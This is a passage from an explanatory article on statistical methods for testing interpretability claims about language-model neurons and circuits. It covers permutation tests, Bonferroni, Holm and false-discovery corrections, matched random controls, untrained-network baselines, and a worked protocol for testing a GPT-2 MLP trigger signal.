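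Balogh defines the "exclusivity" of two neurons as the share of positions where only one fires, out of those where at least one does. For neurons 2123 and 2, it is 95.7%. Neuron 2123 fires at 11.3% of positions and neuron 2 at 78.3%, and two independent neurons with these rates would score 89%. Most of the high score therefore reflects how rarely neuron 2123 fires. Of Balogh's 1,000 random sets of neurons, 220 had a higher average exclusivity than the chosen set, and Balogh accepts that firing rates partly explain the measure.

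### A fair comparison repeats the search

Suppose a researcher scores all 3,072 neurons in a layer, picks the one with the highest score, and compares it with 1,000 others drawn at random. None of the others can score higher, so the formula gives p = 0.001 even if every score is pure noise.

For a fair test, the researcher shuffles the data that produced the scores, scores all 3,072 neurons again, and records the highest score. The researcher does this 1,000 times. If the scores are noise, the real maximum is no more likely to be the largest than any of the 1,000 shuffled maxima.

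Balogh compared the seven consensus neurons and neuron 2123, which came from a search for neurons that separate nearly linear positions from highly nonlinear ones, with 1,000 random sets that only roughly matched their firing rates. The comparison used a different statistic from the search, so the chosen neurons were not guaranteed to stand out, but the two statistics are closely related. No random set came close on the change in the rare neuron's firing rate. This shows that the chosen neurons are unusual among arbitrary neurons, but not that they are unusual among neurons found by a search.

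Shuffling is not quite the right null for this claim. With 500,000 tokens, the firing pattern is surely not noise and would probably appear again on other Wikipedia articles, but it is unclear how unusual it is. One could sort the positions by something unrelated to nonlinearity, such as how far the layer's input points in a random direction, and search for the seven neurons and the one exception that best separate the two ends. Repeating this for 1,000 random directions would show how often such a search finds an equally sharp pattern.

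The same problem affects the gates that Balogh trained for linear replacement. Balogh tried four gate designs at each of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium, measured all of them on the same 12,000 tokens, and kept the best for each layer. At four layers, the best gate gave lower perplexity than the original model, but the largest gain was 0.10%, too small to distinguish from sampling noise with this many tokens.

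If none of the 92 gates had any real effect, each would appear to help half the time. The best of the four gates at each layer would appear to help at 94% of layers (1 − ½⁴) if the gates' errors were unrelated. The true figure would be lower because gates at the same layer share text and a matrix. Chance alone should therefore have produced roughly 11 to 22 layers where the best gate appeared to help. There were only four, so most of the gates probably do a little harm. Those four layers are poor evidence for Balogh's conclusion that the MLP layers are overfitting there.

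Held-out data remove this bias with little extra work. A researcher picks the gate on one half of the text and reports its result on the other. The test half must stay unused until every choice is final, because any change based on it turns it into training data. With Qwen3.5-4B, Lazaridis and colleagues used 32 prompts to pick a first edit and 108 more to refine it, then tested the final version on the 400 new ones. In Gemma, the one-neuron edit had removed every loop on the prompts used to choose it, and testing it on held-out prompts showed how much of that success was due to selection.

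### Corrections for many tests

Testing 92 useless gates at the usual 5% level would produce 4.6 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 99%. Three standard corrections deal with this:

- **Bonferroni** divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests m, so each p-value must be at most 0.05/m.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure.
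- **The false-discovery method** of Benjamini and Hochberg compares the p-value in place i with 0.05 · i/m. It accepts the largest one that is within its limit and all smaller ones.

Suppose a researcher tests five layers and gets the p-values in the left column.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | False-discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
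| 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Layers accepted | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Bonferroni and Holm both keep the chance of any false positive below 5%. Holm never accepts fewer results, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity. The false-discovery method gives a weaker guarantee, that on average at most 5% of the accepted results are false. It also requires the tests to be independent or positively related. It suits a first screening of many neurons when a later experiment will check the ones that pass.

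A permutation test needs many shuffles to reach a strict significance threshold. With 92 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00054, which takes at least 1,839 shuffles to reach. With 3,072 neurons, it takes at least 61,439. A thousand shuffles are enough if each neuron's real score is compared with the highest score from each shuffle, because that highest score is taken over all 3,072 neurons and so already accounts for their number.

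Statistical corrections can't account for choices that nobody counted. Balogh searched for consensus neurons at all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small and describes three phases: single "gateway" neurons in the early layers, no clear structure in the middle, and growing groups of consensus neurons in the late layers. But layer 0 has a consensus neuron, as the late layers do, and layer 9, a late layer, has none. Some orderly account was likely to fit, because there were several kinds of structure to look for and each phase could begin at any layer. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list cherry-picking among the common faults of such research and recommend testing on random or complete data and reporting the failures.

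### Random edits that do equal damage

An effect can be real and survive every statistical correction yet be unrelated to the function the researcher had in mind, because any large enough disturbance makes a model worse at most things. The control is a second intervention that disturbs the model equally but somewhere else, and its usefulness depends on how "equally" is defined.

Most studies compare the chosen neurons with random ones, matching the number of neurons and the layer. Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, use this comparison to decide when a reasoning model can stop. They first found neurons in the last eight MLP layers that keep the model writing after it has stated an answer. In Qwen3-8B, they chose 32 in each layer, or 256 in all. When the model has produced an answer, the method briefly zeroes these neurons, then zeroes two random groups of the same size in the same layers.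 Each time, it measures the stop margin h, which is the logit of the token that ends the reasoning minus the highest other logit.

c = h_target − max(h_random1, h_random2)

d = the larger of |h_random1 − h_normal| and |h_random2 − h_normal|

The model stops if c is at least 6 and d is at most 0.75. It also stops, without a probe, if the stop token is already the most likely token. Suppose the normal margin is −9, zeroing the chosen neurons raises it to −1, and zeroing the two random groups gives −8.6 and −9.3. Then c is 7.6 and d is 0.4, so the model stops. If one random group had raised the margin to −3, c would be 2 and d would be 6. Almost any disturbance would then push the model towards stopping, so its response to zeroing the chosen neurons would mean little.

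Two random groups are far too few for a p-value, since the chosen group would rank first a third of the time by chance. The large required margin and the final test partly make up for this. Qi and Jiang fixed every setting before running the method on 256 new mathematics problems, each with two random seeds. It saved 2.6% of the reasoning tokens after accounting for the probes, lost no correct answers, and beat a version that used a third random group in place of the chosen neurons. But permanently removing weights based on such effects gave no reliable saving and did no better than a random choice. The response also did not predict whether the answer was right (AUC 0.502).

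Matching a control by the number of neurons is not always enough, because neurons differ greatly in how much they add to the residual stream. A stricter control matches the size of the change in the model's predictions. For example, Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3 8B to answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. They measured the shift as the total probability of target-language tokens minus that of English tokens in the first few steps of the answer. A generic disturbance that changes the predictions equally, in KL divergence or entropy, would show how much of such a shift is unrelated to language.

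A researcher can match a random edit on KL divergence by adjusting the edit's strength. For small edits, the divergence grows with the square of the strength, so if a random vector gives a divergence of 0.01, doubling its length gives about 0.04. Matching on entropy addresses the separate possibility that the edit only makes the model more or less confident. A change in confidence alone shifts the total probability on Hindi tokens, as it does for every group of unlikely tokens.

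One edit may change every prediction slightly while another with the same KL divergence ruins a few, so it helps to match edits on more than one measure. But matching on the outcome itself is a mistake. If a researcher strengthens the random edit until it raises the loss as much as the real one, the comparison can no longer show a difference in loss, though it can still show whether each edit raises the loss mainly on certain tokens, such as dates, or on all tokens alike.

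### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has similar false findings. They propose a simple check, which is to apply the same method to networks with random weights. If the results are equally good, training did not create what the method found.

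One study tested probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a network's internal vectors. On 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether the review was positive far better than guessing. The study then randomized BERT's weights 20 times and trained new probes each time. The results for the trained BERT did not differ significantly from those for the random networks at any layer. Even random layers preserve information about which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" are enough for a fair guess. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they had beaten the usual baseline.

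With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, so a layer passes only if it beats all 20. Beating 19 gives p = 0.095. The failure on film reviews is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, especially since the trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. Correcting for testing 12 layers would take at least 239 random networks.

Randomising the whole model cannot separate what the blocks contribute from what the embeddings contribute. In a third test, on how Pythia-160M represents the locations of places, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks above them. The trained model's last layers still did clearly better than this control, so the blocks add information about location that the embeddings lack.

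Balogh ran the consensus analysis on an untrained GPT-2 Small. Neuron 2123 fired at about 78% of positions regardless of how many consensus neurons fired, and the layer's output had the same length throughout. Balogh concludes that training produces the pattern. That is very likely true, but the test was easy to pass, because neuron 2123 has no special role in a network with random weights. A fair test would be to search the untrained network for its own best seven consensus neurons and exception neuron.

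Untrained networks are more useful for checking correlations than for checking ablations. An untrained GPT-2 spreads its probability almost evenly over 50,257 tokens, so its loss is about 10.8 nats. Removing an MLP layer hardly changes that loss, so any trained model will show a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues themselves call this kind of test a very low bar.

### Tests for circuits

The claim that a small part of the network performs a task, and so is a circuit, needs stricter tests than a comparison with random weights. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) sets out three properties of an ideal circuit and a test for each. In the paper, a circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers.

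- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's score should have no relationship to the full model's score on the same prompts. A permutation test checks this.
- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its connections, and record the change. Repeating this gives the effect of removing useless connections. A real connection whose removal has no larger effect is unnecessary. They apply Bonferroni's correction, since they test many connections.

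Two hand-built circuits in artificial models behaved as expected. Of four circuits found in trained models, the one for continuing repeated text passed two tests, and the one for completing code documentation passed the minimality test. In two of the four, Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit imitated the model.

These three tests take the ideal property as the null hypothesis, so a circuit passes when the test finds no fault. With too few prompts, almost any circuit will pass. Shi and colleagues therefore added two tests that require positive evidence. In one, the circuit must imitate the model better than random circuits do. In the other, removing the circuit must do more damage than removing random ones. The researcher sets the difficulty by choosing the size of the random circuits. Beating circuits of the same size only shows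 that the chosen circuit is not arbitrary, and the four discovered circuits are far from arbitrary.

Comparing an MLP layer with the model's other MLP layers is a harder and more informative test than comparing it with random attention heads.

### The right answer by the wrong mechanism

An intervention can pass all these tests and still mislead, if it works through a part of the network that normal text never activates. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built models where this happens and where they know when it happens. They added hidden units to four models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each unit computes

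a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input of a later MLP layer, u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any test prompt. The unit is silent on all of these prompts, so the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes x beyond its normal range can switch the unit on, and many of the units then push the model towards one of the answers. To find out whether an intervention succeeded this way, the researchers run it again with the hidden units switched off.

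On a task of choosing "he" or "she", checking whether an inserted vector resembled the model's usual vectors did not reliably identify interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Two common measures of distance from the usual vectors had AUCs of 0.21–0.46, worse than guessing, because these interventions were closer to the usual vectors than those that used the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden unit, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

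Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen force every later neuron to stay within the range it has on normal prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision survives:

contribution = max(0, margin before − margin after) / typical margin

The margin is the logit difference in favour of the answer that the intervention produced. If the margin falls from 4 to 1 and the model's typical margin is 3, the drop equals a typical margin, so the contribution of abnormal activity is 1. This test had AUCs of 0.82–1.00 when single neurons left their normal range, but at most 0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of values was abnormal. A version that also checks combinations reached 0.73–0.85 in most of those cases but was no better than guessing for Qwen on the pronoun task.

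Methods that search for the most effective intervention are at particular risk. One such method trains a direction in the residual stream so that swapping values along it changes the answer. When hidden units of the more visible kinds were present, 81–100% of the method's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those units.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. But on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes did when the researchers barred the search from the most obvious directions. It is unclear how common the problem is, because the test catches 80–94% of the planted cases with visible neurons but at most 2.6% of those with abnormal combinations.

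Zero ablation of MLP layers is an obvious candidate for this check. A researcher can remove a layer, hold the later neurons to their usual ranges, and measure how much of the damage remains. Later layers may also compensate for the restriction, so the result is only a rough guide to spoofing.

### New text, new models and new hardware

An analysis of 50,000 tokens found almost no correlation between whether a token was a function word and how much using the linear map worsened predictions (0.002 at layer 1 and 0.05 at layer 23). Balogh had concluded from a smaller analysis that function words need nonlinear processing and content words do not, because the direction of the trained logistic gate correlated with whether a token was a function word (0.18–0.62 in GPT-2 Medium and up to 0.70 in other models). Lists of tokens that seemed to need the nonlinearity also did not hold up on other Wikipedia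 articles or on fiction.

The reversal arises partly because the two correlations measure different things. Function words correlated with the gate's score, but that score is a poor guide to how much the intervention harms next-token predictions. If the gate's score had a correlation of 0.1 with that harm, then even a correlation of 0.6 between function words and the score would imply a correlation of only about 0.06 between function words and the harm, unless they were also connected in some other way. Measuring the harm directly would have shown this weak link on the original text. The new text did show that the token lists were unreliable, although they had looked convincing on the articles that produced them. Balogh recommends testing on other collections of text as standard practice.

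Repeating an analysis on the same text can also give a different answer. Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 experiment with the same code and settings on a different graphics processor. The AUC for wrong-mechanism successes fell from 0.72 to 0.51 for one detector and from 0.86 to 0.76 for their own test. The number of such successes fell from 246 to 66. They attribute the change to the steps that compute or train directions, where small numerical differences can lead to a different solution. They report only averages over many experiments. Lazaridis and colleagues similarly found that two answers that looped in one program for running models did not loop in another.

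A plain ablation involves no training, so its average loss should be far more stable than results from trained gates, fitted directions or anything that depends on sampled text. Qi and Jiang sorted reasoning states into four types, such as verification and revision, to see whether the neurons they studied affected some types more than others. The differences between types changed with the random seed. The results did not meet the condition Qi and Jiang had set in advance for continuing, so they dropped the idea before the held-out test.

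Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026) turns this kind of discipline into a three-stage procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate. The researcher first writes down a prediction and a threshold for success before creating the test data, then runs controlled interventions at several strengths. Finally, the claim has to hold in a new setting without adjustment. Bugaud tried the procedure on small recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time. The prediction distinguished 300 newly trained networks with an AUC of 0.97, and it held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their thresholds.

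The 13 failures are the most useful figure for other researchers, because a typical paper would have left them out. Training 300 new large language models is not realistic, so researchers have to use fresh text and a few existing model families instead.

Replications, negative results and partial findings rarely appear as papers, so Lan and colleagues propose an open platform for reporting them. They describe two reviewed papers that reached opposite conclusions about how a network performs the same task, and a third that found both partly right but impossible to compare because of their methods. Much of the work on trigger signals in MLP layers comes from single-author preprints on GPT-2 models. One independent replication of that work would add more than another analysis of the same text.

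### A protocol for testing a trigger signal

One example is the claim that the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small matters less where all seven consensus neurons fire. In Balogh's published data, removing the layer appears to raise the loss by 0.10 nats at these positions and 0.16 nats on average, a gap of 0.06. The following test would take little computation.

**1. Written hypothesis.** The hypothesis is that skipping the layer at positions where all seven neurons fire harms predictions by at least 0.03 nats less per skipped position than skipping it at random positions. This margin is half the published gap, in case that gap is somewhat exaggerated. The hypothesis also has to specify the texts, the measure, the replacement for the layer's output, and the definition of firing, because Balogh's two preprints seem to use different definitions. Mean ablation is a better choice of replacement than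 zero ablation.

**2. Comparison with rate-matched random gates.** This test runs the model once with the layer and once without it, and stores the difference in loss, d, at each position. It then creates 999 random gates by sliding the real signal along each document. Because this is the last layer, the stored differences show how much every gate raises the loss without another run. In an earlier layer, each gate would need its own run. If the real gate raises the loss less than all 999 random gates, p is 0.001.

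**3. Matching tokens.** The signal may only reflect token type. For example, skipping the layer might raise the loss by 0.40 nats on word fragments and 0.10 on whole words, whether or not the signal fires, while the signal fires mostly on whole words.

| Token type | Signal fires | Signal doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| Word fragments | 200 positions, 0.40 nats | 800 positions, 0.40 nats |
| Whole words | 800 positions, 0.10 nats | 200 positions, 0.10 nats |
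| All | 1,000 positions, 0.16 nats | 1,000 positions, 0.34 nats |

The signal appears to save 0.18 nats and would easily beat the random gates, yet it adds nothing to the token type. The remedy is to compare positions that have the same token:

D = Σ_w (n_w / n) · (average d for w elsewhere − average d for w where the signal fires)

Here w is a token, n_w is the number of times the signal fires on it, and n is the sum of n_w over tokens that occur in both groups. In the example, D is zero. Also matching on the length of the layer's output would make the test stricter.

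**4. Allowing for related tokens.** Tokens in the same document are related, so the test recomputes D in 10,000 resamples of whole documents. The hypothesis passes if the entire 95% interval lies above 0.03 nats. If the interval contains 0.03, the test needs more documents.

**5. Second corpus.** This check repeats the test on fiction or computer code, with the same neurons, threshold and margin. If D stays positive but falls below the margin, the signal works mainly on Wikipedia.

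**6. Replication in a second model.** The experimenter has to choose new neurons in GPT-2 Medium by applying the original rule to one set of documents, then run steps 2 to 5 on another set. A gated model such as Llama would be a harder test and would need a new definition of firing.

If the hypothesis must pass in both collections and both models, no correction for multiple tests is needed, because a false claim would have to pass all four tests. If passing any one of them were enough, each test would need a corrected significance threshold of 0.0125.
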